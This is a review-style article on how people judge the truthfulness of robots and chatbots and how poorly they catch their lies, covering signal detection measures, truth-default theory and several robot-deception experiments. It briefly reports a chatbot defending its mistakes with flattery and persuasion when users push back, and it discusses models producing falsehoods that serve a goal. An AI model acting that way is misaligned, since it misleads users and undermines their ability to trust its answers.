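# Trusting Machines and Failing to Catch Their Lies: Perceived Truthfulness and Lie Detection in AI and Robots

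## Measuring trust in a speaker and the ability to catch lies

Perceived truthfulness is listeners' rating of how honest a speaker or statement is. Lie detection accuracy is the share of true and false statements that listeners classify correctly. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people distinguish other people's lies from truths. More recently, researchers have run similar tests in which the speakers are social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture or facial expression, or chatbots, which run on large language models (AI systems that learn from text to generate language). In some experiments, listeners rate the machine as more truthful than a person and still miss its falsehoods. In others, they rate it as less truthful than a person. Trust in a speaker and skill at catching that speaker's lies are different quantities, and researchers can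 easily measure one while meaning to measure the other.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of car accidents, surgery and missed work deadlines, half of them honest and half deceptive. Each account came with a verdict of truthful or deceptive from an invented AI lie detector, along with a confidence score. For one group, the researchers set the verdicts to be right only 54% of the time, so a participant could read an honest account of a collision and see it labeled deceptive with high confidence.

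Participants followed this program less than the other group followed one that was right 89% of the time, which seems sensible. But they also strayed further from a verdict the higher the program's confidence in it, especially when it was an accusation of lying, and their changes either made no difference to the program's performance or made it worse. So they did distrust the program, but they didn't direct that distrust at the false verdicts.

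### Lies, misleading truths and errors

Whether the false verdict was a lie depends on what the speaker believed and intended. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. An honest error is also false, but the speaker believes it. A misleading truth contains no false statement, as when a seller says that a car passed last year's inspection but doesn't mention that it failed this year's. Deception includes lies and misleading truths, but not honest errors.

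*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises a theory that messages deceive by covertly breaking the ordinary rules of conversation, through falsehood, the wrong amount of information, irrelevance or obscurity. The theory predicts that omission is the most common method. This is a problem for measuring lie detection, because a test in which people judge each sentence "true" or "false" cannot register an omission.

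The words "believes" and "so that" are hard to apply to machines, because people dispute whether a machine has beliefs or intentions. The invented lie detector is an easy case because only the researchers had intentions. The same is true of a robot that recites a false line from a script, or a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to push a false claim. It is harder to classify a falsehood that a language model produces without any such instruction. If the model gives the correct answer in other settings, and the false one appears where it serves some goal from its training or prompt, there is a fair argument for calling the falsehood a lie in a functional sense. If the model gives the same wrong answer everywhere, "error" fits better.

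Whether there is a mind behind a machine's statement matters less for measuring listeners than one might expect, because the listener's task is the same either way. The experimenter has to know that the statement is false and that the machine presents it as true. A machine's lie can then mean a false statement that a machine delivers because its designers, its operators, its instructions or its own goals (if it has any) favour deceiving the listener.

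Listeners' beliefs about a speaker's intention affect their answers. Boston College described research by Isaac Handley-Miner and colleagues on how people decide what counts as true. Suppose someone knows that 114 people attended an event, and one source reports 109 while another reports 100. The person is likely to accept 100 as true, assuming the source was estimating, although 109 is closer. "Is this statement true?" and "Is this speaker lying?" are therefore different questions. A listener who dismisses a robot's false statement as a glitch would answer no to both, which counts as catching the falsehood only under the first wording.

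Recognising that a speaker is a machine is a separate task from deciding whether to trust it or catching its lies. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers, found that people recognise deepfakes, which are AI-generated material that passes for real, no better than if they were guessing. That result concerns the source of the material, which doesn't determine whether the content is true or whether people believe it. A synthetic voice can read out a correct train timetable, and a person who knows that the speaker is a robot can still believe its false statements.

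### Ratings, behaviour and classification

Researchers measure trust and lie detection in three main ways, and a study of robot faces used the first two together. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) sat 32 people in front of a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, and varied the size and shape of its eyes and the width of its eyebrows to make eight faces. Participants rated each face from one to seven on five statements, including that the robot was deceptive, that it had integrity and that it was reliable. The researchers combined these ratings into one score.

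The same participants also played a trust game with each face. In this game, an investor receives tokens and decides how many to give to a partner. The game multiplies that amount, typically by three or four, and the partner then chooses how much to give back. Because the partner can keep everything, the number of tokens the investor hands over serves as a behavioural measure of trust.

Participants trusted robots with round eyes more than those with narrow eyes, as measured by both ratings and money. The ratings also depended on the combination of eye size and eye shape, with averages ranging from 3.33 for small, narrow eyes with thick brows to 4.55 for small, round eyes with thin brows. The money showed no such pattern. Participants could not talk to the robot and never learned how many tokens it would return, so they had no statement to check and no way to be right or wrong. Both measures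 can therefore show that people trust one face more than another, but not whether that trust is deserved.

A person's general disposition to trust may not carry over to their judgments of particular statements. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) asked people how readily they trust others, then had them mark ambiguous claims, such as that drinking alcohol lowers core body temperature, as probably true or probably false. Across three studies with 679 participants, more trusting people did not mark more of the claims as true. The claims were general-knowledge items with little at stake, so the result may not extend to face-to-face lies. It is still a good reason not to use a trust questionnaire as a substitute for measuring belief.

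Classification is the measure that can show whether people catch lies. Participants hear or read a mixture of truths and lies, usually in equal numbers, and label each statement as one or the other. The experimenter knows which statements are lies, and so can calculate the share of truths that participants believed and the share of lies that they caught.

Ratings can also measure trust and lie detection separately, provided that researchers collect them for both truths and lies. The average rating across all statements measures perceived truthfulness, and the difference between the average ratings for truths and lies measures discrimination. A study that reports only the overall average measures trust but not discrimination.

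### How well people catch other people's lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, provides the standard baseline for lie detection. The judges were adults who decided in real time whether strangers were lying, without training or a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 judges assessed 16 messages, each under a minute long and from a different speaker.

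Judges were right about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only about 47% of lies. This gap comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are, and judges called about 57% of the messages true. One explanation is Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, according to which people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. Average accuracy rarely varied much between samples of judges. Fewer than one in seven samples averaged above 60%, and the best averaged 73%.

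Most of these judges watched recordings with sound, but the baseline probably applies, at least roughly, to a chatbot's text too. In the experiments that compared media directly, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in how well judges told lies from truths in written transcripts, audio, and video with sound. Judges did worse with silent video than with any of these, and their accuracy was close to chance.

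Whether 54% accuracy is poor depends on what it is compared with. The gap between truths and lies is about 0.4 standard deviations when measured against the spread between judges, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments from five countries, also reports performance that is poor in absolute terms but statistically well above chance. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 figures remain the reference point, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines their data using truth-default theory, with particular attention to truth bias and the practice of testing people on equal numbers of truths and lies.

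### Separating skill from willingness to believe

A listener who believes every statement scores 50% on an even mix of truths and lies, and so does a listener who believes none. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgments on noisy evidence, provides a way to measure the ability to tell truths from lies separately from the willingness to believe. In this model, each statement gives the listener an impression of honesty that varies in strength. Impressions from truths form one bell curve, and impressions from lies form another that is slightly lower on the scale and overlaps heavily with the first. The listener sets a threshold on that scale and believes any statement whose impression falls above it.

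Let H be the share of truths that the listener believes and F the share of lies that the listener believes. Two numbers then describe the listener:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

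Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves, and it is zero for a listener who cannot tell truths from lies. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. With H and F defined as above, a negative c means the listener tends to answer "true" when unsure.

Percentage correct mixes the ability to tell lies from truths with the tendency to trust the speaker. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from memory research, in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. Another says "old" much more often, and is right about 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet d′, which measures the ability to tell old faces from new, is about 2 for both. The second person remembers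 faces just as well but needs less evidence to say "old".

In this example, a human and a machine each make 100 true statements and 100 false ones. Listeners believe the human's true statements at a rate of H = 0.61 and the false ones at a rate of F = 0.53, close to Bond and DePaulo's averages. The machine's rates are invented, on the assumption that listeners rely on the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are objective and precise. They therefore believe more of both its true statements (H = 0.75) and its false ones (F = 0.68).

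| | Human speaker | Machine speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Truths believed (of 100) | 61 | 75 |
| Lies believed (of 100) | 53 | 68 |
| Lies caught (of 100) | 47 | 32 |
| All statements believed | 57% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 53.5% |
| z(H) | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| z(F) | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Response criterion, c | −0.18 | −0.57 |

The listeners are no worse at telling the machine's truths from its lies. Sensitivity is about 0.2 in both columns, and accuracy barely changes. Only the threshold for believing a statement differs, so listeners believe 15 more of every 100 lies from the machine and 14 more of every 100 truths. Higher trust therefore does not require worse discrimination. Measuring only accuracy would hide the difference between the two speakers, and measuring only the lies caught could make listeners seem less skilled with the machine.

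Real data show the same pattern as the invented numbers for the machine. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, the share of messages that judges called true had essentially no relationship with the share they judged correctly (r = −.008). In studies where judges caught more lies, they also mistook more truths for lies, and Bond and DePaulo attribute most of the variation to differences in threshold.

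In *Human vs Robot Lie Detector*, Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues had people watch 20 videos of players describing picture cards to a humanoid robot, some truthfully and some not, and ran the survey as a contest to spot the most false descriptions. The judges correctly identified 52.8% of the truths and 55.4% of the lies, so they didn't show the usual truth bias. Calculated from those averages, d′ is about 0.21 and c is about +0.03. The contest may have made the judges more suspicious, but it doesn't seem to have made them better at telling lies from truths.

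Markowitz and Levine found a more extreme version of this pattern with AI systems as the judges. They gave four language models source texts from one or another of seven theories of deception and had them judge 700 statements. The choice of theory made little difference to accuracy, which averaged 54.5%, but the share of statements the models judged true ranged from 32% under one theory to 88% under another.

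The effect of a low threshold on accuracy depends on how often the speaker lies. Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the proportion of honest messages in three experiments and found that accuracy rose linearly with it. The table implies the same pattern. If 90 of every 100 statements are true, and H and F stay the same, listeners are right about 60% of the human's statements and 71% of the machine's. If only 10 in 100 are true, the figures are 48% and 36%. Believing a machine more readily therefore improves accuracy when the machine is mostly honest and reduces it when the machine mostly lies, but the usual test hides both effects because it uses equal numbers of truths and lies.

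Signal detection measures can be hard to calculate when each participant judges only a few statements, as often happens in experiments with robots. A participant who hears four statements and believes them all has H = 1 and F = 1, and z has no finite value at 1. Researchers must then either adjust the data or use a statistical model that pools data across participants.

An experiment in which the machine only lies poses a bigger risk because it measures only F, the share of lies that listeners believe. Suppose that listeners believe 68% of a robot's lies. If they would also have believed 75% of its truths, their sensitivity (d′) is the ordinary 0.2 and they are just more trusting. If they would have believed only 61% of its truths, d′ is about −0.19, and the robot's lies sound more honest to them than its truths do. Listeners catch 32 of 100 lies in both cases, so researchers can distinguish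 the two only by also testing true statements from the same robot.

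## Why people believe by default, and what makes them suspicious

Listeners in lie detection experiments tend to answer "true" even when they know that some speakers are lying. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, found this in his first deception experiment, as a graduate student. Even the participants he and a colleague had made highly suspicious believed more statements than they doubted. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first blamed lazy thinking. He later decided that the habit is good, because communication could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time.

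### From belief to verdict

Levine (2014) gave the first article-length account of truth-default theory. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the theory's steps, a student asks a chatbot for sources on a topic, and one of the articles the chatbot lists doesn't exist.

The student copies the reference into an essay without considering that it might be false. This passive belief lasts until a strong enough trigger makes them suspicious. An unfamiliar journal title might not be enough, but an empty result in the library catalogue probably would be. The student then looks for evidence, perhaps in the journal's table of contents. Strong evidence leads them to actively judge the reference false or genuine. If the search settles nothing, they go back to believing it passively.

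Because people return to belief after an inconclusive search, the theory predicts truth bias even among participants who know they are taking a lie detection test. People who never wonder whether a speaker is honest are harder to study, because asking them is itself a trigger. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, puts the accuracy of such people at detecting lies close to zero. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, though this claim rests on researchers' common experience, not a count, and those participants had little reason to check. But if Levine is right, a study that asks people to rate a robot's honesty will overstate how often they would catch its lies in ordinary use.

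Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models about whether messages were truthful. According to *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), which repeated part of the work with newer models, the messages included honest and fake hotel reviews and examples of deception between people. The human judges were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the messages true, while the language models called 67–99% true. Because people produced the messages, the study can't show whether people also believe machines by default.

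### Which triggers a machine supplies

*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists the theory's main triggers for suspicion: a motive to lie, behaviour that people associate with lying, contradictions within the message, conflict with what the listener knows, and information from a third party. Robots and chatbots supply some of these triggers much less readily than people do.

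Knowing a speaker's motive can help far more than watching the speaker. In one experiment that Sánchez and colleagues describe, judges who knew only the speakers' incentives were right 97% of the time, while judges who saw only their behaviour were right 51% of the time. Judges with both kinds of information were right 76% of the time, so seeing the behaviour made them less accurate. A chatbot has no obvious career or reputation to protect, so a listener has to think of the company or operator behind it to see a motive. Even when a speaker's motives are plain, listeners may not think about them. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which recognising a speaker as a well-known politician was not enough to make people consider whether the statements were true.

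Most people say they would look for dishonest demeanour rather than a motive to lie. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes a survey that asked people in 75 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. About 64% mentioned an averted gaze and 28% mentioned nervousness, while fewer than 1% mentioned motive. A text chatbot has no gaze, and a robot looks away only by design or because of a fault. Listeners may lose little accuracy without these cues, because many liars seem honest and many honest people seem shifty. But they would have fewer occasions to become suspicious, which would shift their response criterion towards "true" without necessarily changing their sensitivity.

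The last of four experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* supported the view that truth bias depends on whether a statement seems internally consistent. A chatbot can contradict itself in a long conversation, for instance by giving two dates for the same event. Contradictions are probably rarer within a single answer, and a robot that recites one scripted line can hardly contradict itself. People could be more inclined to believe machines in these short exchanges.

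Conflict with known facts is probably the most useful trigger for suspicion, with machines as with people. Sánchez and colleagues cite a small meta-analysis of how people had discovered lies in everyday life. About 82% of the signs people reported were things like physical evidence, informed third parties or a confession, and only 17% came from the liar's behaviour. Such studies miss lies that nobody discovered, and one later study did not find the same pattern. If a robot says there are three cups on a table that holds two, anyone in the room can see the error. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have no facts to check the answer against.

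Warnings from third parties can trigger suspicion, and machines probably attract more of them than individual people do. Users can learn from a news report, a teacher or a notice beside the chat window that chatbots make things up. Most of these warnings are general and don't identify which statement is false. Specific warnings can fail too. Pantazi and colleagues (2018) note that people tend to believe information even when they have been told it is inaccurate.

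### Checking what a machine says

A suspicious user's easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask it again, but this may be a poor check. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a "probing effect", in which people believe a speaker more after hearing someone question them but don't judge honesty more accurately. Only questions that draw out useful information help. A chatbot may also defend its mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals challenged a model's mistakes. The more they pushed back, the more persuasion techniques the model used, including flattery.

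Outside evidence is a better check. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to people who have no reason to look for it, beginning with students who used references that AI had invented. Levine argues that belief serves people well because most information is accurate enough, and that fact-checking is the best way to assess the rest. But people don't consider whether a statement is true until something prompts them to, which leaves them vulnerable to misinformation. A student could have exposed a false reference in a minute but had no reason to check it.

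Automated fact-checking might get round this problem, since a program can check every statement whether or not anyone is suspicious, but it would have to be accurate. Levine's essay also discusses experiments with AI as a lie detector. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends. In interviews about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of the people to be lying. MSUToday (2025) reported that in one study it was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

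Those results have limited bearing on fact-checking, because judging a person's honesty is different from looking up a claim in reliable records. The results also depend on the model. Barkett and colleagues found that when the prompt mentioned possible deception, OpenAI's o3 classified 74.5% of hotel reviews correctly and called about half of them true. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, called 93% of them true.

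### When belief pays

Levine's case for the default depends on most statements being honest. The Park–Levine formula, which he developed with Hee Sun Park, shows how much that matters:

accuracy = p·T + (1 − p)·L

Here p is the share of statements that are honest, T is the listener's accuracy on truths and L is the listener's accuracy on lies. The formula can also be written as L + p(T − L), so if T is larger than L, as it is for listeners with a truth bias, overall accuracy rises in a straight line as the speaker becomes more honest. The line is steeper when the gap between T and L is wider. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues found this linear effect both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

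In the opening example, T was 0.61 and L was 0.47 for the human speaker, and T was 0.75 and L was 0.32 for the machine. If 90% of each speaker's statements are honest, the formula gives:

human: 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.596

machine: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.707

This is where the opening example's figures of 60% and 71% come from. For every 1,000 statements, listeners believe 68 of the machine's lies, compared with 53 of the human's. They reject 225 of the machine's truths, compared with 351 of the human's. Because they trust the machine more, they believe 126 more truths and 15 more lies.

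Accuracy gives these two errors equal weight, but one can do more harm than the other. On these numbers, the extra trust does more harm than good if believing a lie is more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a truth. That could easily be true for advice about a drug dose, but probably isn't for a film recommendation.

The formula also shows why a very suspicious judge does badly with a mostly honest speaker. If 90% of statements were honest, a judge with Gemini's accuracy of 19.5% on truths and 85.8% on lies would classify only 26% of them correctly.

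### Belief as an informed guess

The calculation keeps T and L fixed while p changes, but real listeners might notice or expect that a speaker lies a lot, and adjust. The psychologist Chris Street builds his rival account, *ALIED* (Street, 2015), on this kind of adjustment. He argues that people first use whatever they know about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false. If that information is weak or missing, they rely on what they know about the situation, for instance that most people are honest or that salespeople often lie. On this account, truth bias is an informed guess, and where people expect lies, the same process produces a bias towards answering "lie".

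Some evidence favours Street. Police officers, who expect many people to lie to them, tend to judge statements as lies. Street also found less truth bias among people who could answer "unsure" than among those who had to choose "true" or "lie", which suggests that some apparent belief is guesswork. The same could be true in robot experiments that force participants to choose. Levine replies that he has never seen a lie bias in his own data, even among suspicious participants. Other researchers have at least seen the truth bias disappear, as in the contest to spot false descriptions given to a humanoid robot.

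The accounts differ most clearly over what happens when listeners expect a speaker to lie. Street predicts that accuracy will then rise with the share of lies, the reverse of the usual pattern. The Park–Levine formula could still describe this result, because it is only a weighted average of accuracy on truths (T) and accuracy on lies (L). L would be larger than T, which would reverse the slope of the line.

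Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that comes before a judgment of "lie" can count as a trigger. This makes the theory hard to test on machines. If listeners doubt a robot, a defender of the theory can say that its being a robot was the trigger, and if they believe it, that there was no trigger. To test the theory, researchers would have to specify in advance which features of a machine should cause suspicion.

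Street's account explains how people make judgments but is less useful for explaining why some people never think to make one. Levine and Street (2024) compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and concluded that the two propose very different mechanisms but often predict the same behaviour. An experiment that finds high trust in a robot will therefore rarely favour one theory over the other.

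A third view, interpersonal deception theory, holds that people do sense whether a speaker is being honest. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to one of the theory's proponents, disputes this. It argues that people tell lies from truths with only about 54% accuracy, so any such sense is probably weak. The share of lies also still affects accuracy in live conversation, where the theory predicts that listeners have the best chance of detecting deception.

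### Whether distrust of AI weakens the default

Many people who use chatbots say they distrust AI. If Street is right, this distrust should make them less likely to believe what a chatbot tells them, especially when they know little about the subject. If Levine is right, it should matter only when it comes to mind as they read the answer. For example, a student can agree that chatbots invent references and still paste a chatbot's reference into an essay. The finding about politicians supports Levine here, as does the earlier result that people's general readiness to trust others did not predict how many ambiguous claims they marked as true.

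Fresh reminders about AI do seem to make people more suspicious. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that giving people information about generative AI made them believe the news less. The participants had just been told about AI, so the result may not extend to someone who formed a low opinion of chatbots months ago.

Research on human speakers gives little reason to expect that general distrust would improve lie detection. Levine reports that suspicion raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths, so the two effects roughly cancel when lies and truths are equally common. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) defend their finding that people whom researchers had made distrustful became less accurate about both. Levine doubts that finding because it differs so much from hundreds of others.

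## Experiments with robots that lie or cheat

The most direct way to compare robots with people would be to have the same listeners classify true and false statements from both and rate how truthful each speaker seemed. No such experiment is known, so the comparison has to rely on separate studies. Some compare robots with people without measuring lie detection, while others show people believing a robot's lies but don't test whether those people also believe a person's lies.

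### Robots compared with people

Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *Humanoid Robots*, came closest to a direct test. They showed 338 German speakers a one-minute video of a speech about a 2019 education reform. The speaker was a person in their twenties, a humanoid robot (Pepper or Nao), or a smart speaker from Amazon or Google. The speech either gave accurate information, for instance that the reform had raised students' allowances, or falsely claimed that the government was about to reverse the reform and cut payments. Each participant watched one speaker give one version, then rated that speaker's competence, trustworthiness and goodwill towards the listener.

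Participants rated the humans as clearly more trustworthy and better-intentioned than either kind of machine, so in this experiment people did not find machines more truthful. They rated the humans as slightly more competent than the robots, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but not significantly more competent than the smart speakers.

Finkel and Krämer found no significant difference in ratings between the accurate and false versions of the speech, whichever kind of speaker gave them. Yet the falsehood was not especially hard to spot, since the two versions differed in credibility by about 44 points on a scale from 1 to 101 when 47 people read candidate texts in a pilot test. Perhaps participants in the main experiment doubted the claim but did not hold it against the speaker, as people might with a newsreader. Finkel and Krämer suggest that participants paid little attention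 to accuracy because nothing depended on it.

The experiment could also have missed a small difference. If listeners had the usual sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, their ratings of honest and dishonest speakers would differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A study of this size would miss a difference that small about half the time. Participants also did not classify the speech as truth or lie, so the study has no accuracy figure to compare with the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for human speakers.

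*Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues in which people saw either two humans or a human and a robot play a competitive game, honestly or not. People judged both the cheating robot and the cheating human less trustworthy, but cheating made only the robot seem more intelligent. The experiment doesn't show whether people are as good at catching a robot cheating as they are at catching a human.

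### How rarely researchers measure detection

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed experiments on deception in human–robot interaction (HRI). They found 16 that met their criteria, published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants. More than half of the participants came from one study of 1,565 people by Andres Rosero. Two of the smallest studies had 14 participants each.

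Eight of the 16 studies measured trust, and eight measured what the review calls "perception of deception", which was rarely lie detection in the usual sense. For example, researchers asked whether anything about the robot's behaviour had seemed unusual, or whether it had outwitted the participant. In one study, they asked how happy the robot's smile looked. The measures closest to lie-detection accuracy came from studies of misleading movements, in which people guessed where a robot was heading.

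The review lists no measure of how accurately people tell a robot's lies from its true statements, so robots have no counterpart to Bond and DePaulo's baseline. The outcomes varied so much that Esposito and colleagues did not attempt a meta-analysis. They also note that few studies directly compare people's reactions to human and robot deception. Rosero's study examined how the two compare, but they list its outcome as trust.

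### Lies that people missed

In one of the reviewed experiments, by Marynel Vázquez and colleagues (2011), 24 university students played a whack-a-mole game with a robot as referee. In its honest mode, the robot announced the real winner of each round. In its balancing mode, it gave the win to the player who had lost the most rounds among those who responded within a set time, even if another player had been faster. The set time was half a second in one version and a full second in another.

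Many players could not tell which of the two modes the robot was using. Suspicion rose among players who went from the honest referee to the balancing one, but players who met the balancing referee first showed no matching change. Perhaps starting with the honest referee gave players something to compare later decisions with, while those who started with the balancing referee had no reason to find its decisions odd.

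Trust also changed with the order, falling when the balancing referee followed the honest one and rising when the honest referee came second. If players had become more or less trusting as the session went on, both groups would have changed in the same direction. Their trust therefore seems to have followed the robot's honesty to some extent, even though many of them could not identify the mode. This tentatively suggests that a listener's ratings can contain information that answers to a direct question do not reveal, but 24 players is a small sample and the researchers made several comparisons.

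A false statement can also change what people do. In *Lying About Lying*, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023) had a robot assistant falsely warn drivers in a simulation about police. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. According to Esposito and colleagues, 45% of the drivers complied in person and 31% online, compared with a figure of 11% among people who drove without a robot. The review describes that 11% as drivers who broke the speed limit, but this is probably a slip. A police warning should make people slow down, so the comparison makes sense only if all three figures are for drivers who kept to the limit. If so, online drivers who heard the robot's lie were almost three times as likely to keep to the limit as people who drove without a robot.

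The in-person drivers who complied said the robot knew more about the situation than they did. They could not see over the horizon to check, so deferring to it was reasonable. The higher rate in person could easily be chance, since 45% of 20 people is only nine drivers, though it might also mean that a robot in the room is more convincing.

Compliance is also an imperfect measure of belief. Drivers might slow down out of caution while doubting the warning, or believe it but speed anyway out of impatience. The review also doesn't mention any drivers who heard a true warning, so the results can't show how well drivers distinguish true warnings from false ones.

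Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, asked about belief more directly. Their participants were 22 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Japanese middle school. A Furhat, the robot head that Barrow and Moore used in their trust game, gave ten short talks in a human voice. It had a human face for 11 pupils and an anime face for the other 11.

Eight of the talks were deceptive. In one, the robot described Suriname, a tropical country, as a cold place where people eat penguins for dinner. In another, it gave pupils a sales pitch for a sugarcane drink. The two honest talks were a description of Monaco and some general encouragement. Pupils answered yes or no when asked whether the robot was telling the truth and whether they believed it completely.

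Most pupils thought the robot was truthful, and all of them were surprised when the researchers revealed the deception. They were more cautious about acting on what it said. Two of the talks ended with a sales pitch, one for the drink and one for a trip to the site of an invented battle with bears. The 11 pupils who saw the human face accepted 13 of the 22 offers made to them. Those who saw the anime face accepted less often, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

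Pupils were also more likely to believe the robot completely when it had a human face (p = 0.01). This p-value overstates the evidence because the comparison pooled several answers from each pupil, leaving far fewer independent observations than responses. The human face also opened its mouth wider and moved more expressively, so the pupils may have been responding to the animation rather than its human appearance.

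The pupils knew little that they could check the talks against. Some had never heard of Suriname or Monaco and thought the robot was slurring its words. Of those who saw the human face, only one wrote a suspicious comment, saying that people can't eat penguins. This fits the earlier evidence that people discover lies mainly through outside facts. Pupils who saw the anime face raised more doubts, and one compared the robot's manner to telemarketing.

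This was close to a lie detection test, but the pupils answered the truth question about eight deceptive talks and only one honest one, so there is very little evidence of how readily they believed the robot when it was honest. The question was also hard to apply to some of the talks. In one, the robot campaigned for votes in a debate over whether the law should make people buy ice cream for their friends, and "yes, it was telling the truth" could mean several things. Even so, the study is good evidence that a robot in a classroom can pass off absurd claims as fact. Salem and Sumi didn't test a human teacher, so we don't know whether one would have fooled as many of the pupils.

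People may believe a robot's false statement even if the robot makes them uneasy. In the two experiments in *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained misleading information. The researchers attributed the statement to a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. Robots that look almost human can cause unease and mistrust, so the researchers expected people to believe these robots less.

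The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted the robot. The researchers conclude that people may dislike or distrust some robots and still believe them. If so, low trust ratings are little assurance that people will reject a robot's falsehoods. But people read the statement rather than hearing the robot speak, which may have made its appearance easy to ignore. The experiments also compared robots only with one another, so they can't show whether a human witness would have misled people more or less.

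As Esposito and colleagues describe them, the experiments by Vázquez and by Rogers did not include a person who told the same lies, so they leave open whether people respond differently when a robot lies. A human referee could probably have hidden a half-second adjustment too, and a human passenger who warned of police might have slowed just as many drivers.

### What happens when people notice

Trust usually falls once people learn that a robot has deceived them. In the driving simulation, trust fell after drivers learned the warning was false, both in person and online, whether or not the robot apologised. In another study in the review, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed the participant. The 14 participants, all adults, then gave it fewer tokens in a trust game and rated it less trustworthy. In a third study, 37 people played a memory card game with a robot that suggested which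 cards to pick. They rated it less reliable when its suggestions were wrong, and the more wrong suggestions it made, the less willing they were to accept later ones.

In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the deception was obvious. Turkish ice cream vendors tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and whisking it away. The researchers built a robot arm that did the same with a model cone. They analysed ratings from 90 people, each of whom took the cone once in a simple handover and once after a series of tricks, in random order. Nobody had told them to expect tricks.

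The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the type of handover accounts for once variation due to other factors is excluded. By convention, 0.14 or more is large.

| Rating of the robot or experience | Effect of the tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness | Higher | 0.52 |
| Reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
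| Transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Competence | Higher | 0.06 |

The tricks lowered ratings of the robot's reliability much more than ratings of its ethics. People seem to have marked the robot down mainly for being hard to predict, and only secondarily for being dishonest. A single trust score would combine the two, so a fall in trust after a deception may not mean that people consider the robot a liar. Routines half or twice the standard length produced much the same ratings, so people didn't have to be deceived for long.

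People also enjoyed being tricked, and those who had the longest routine would have paid about $9.87 for an ice cream from the teasing robot, compared with $4.59 from the straightforward one. The experiment didn't include a human vendor, so it is unclear whether one would lose as much trust for the same performance. Customers who know the routine would probably forgive a human vendor, but they might forgive a familiar robot too.

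Heimann Saadon and colleagues had 48 people bet chocolate coins on the location of a card, with one lamp-like robot as the dealer and another as an adviser. For half of the participants, the adviser gave nine correct tips, then deceived them with a wrong one in a final double-or-nothing round. The two robots then turned towards each other and celebrated. For the other half, all ten tips were correct.

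Hardly anyone tested the adviser's tips. This was sensible in terms of accuracy, because someone who always followed the dishonest adviser would have been right nine times out of ten. But they would have lost all their winnings on the one false tip.

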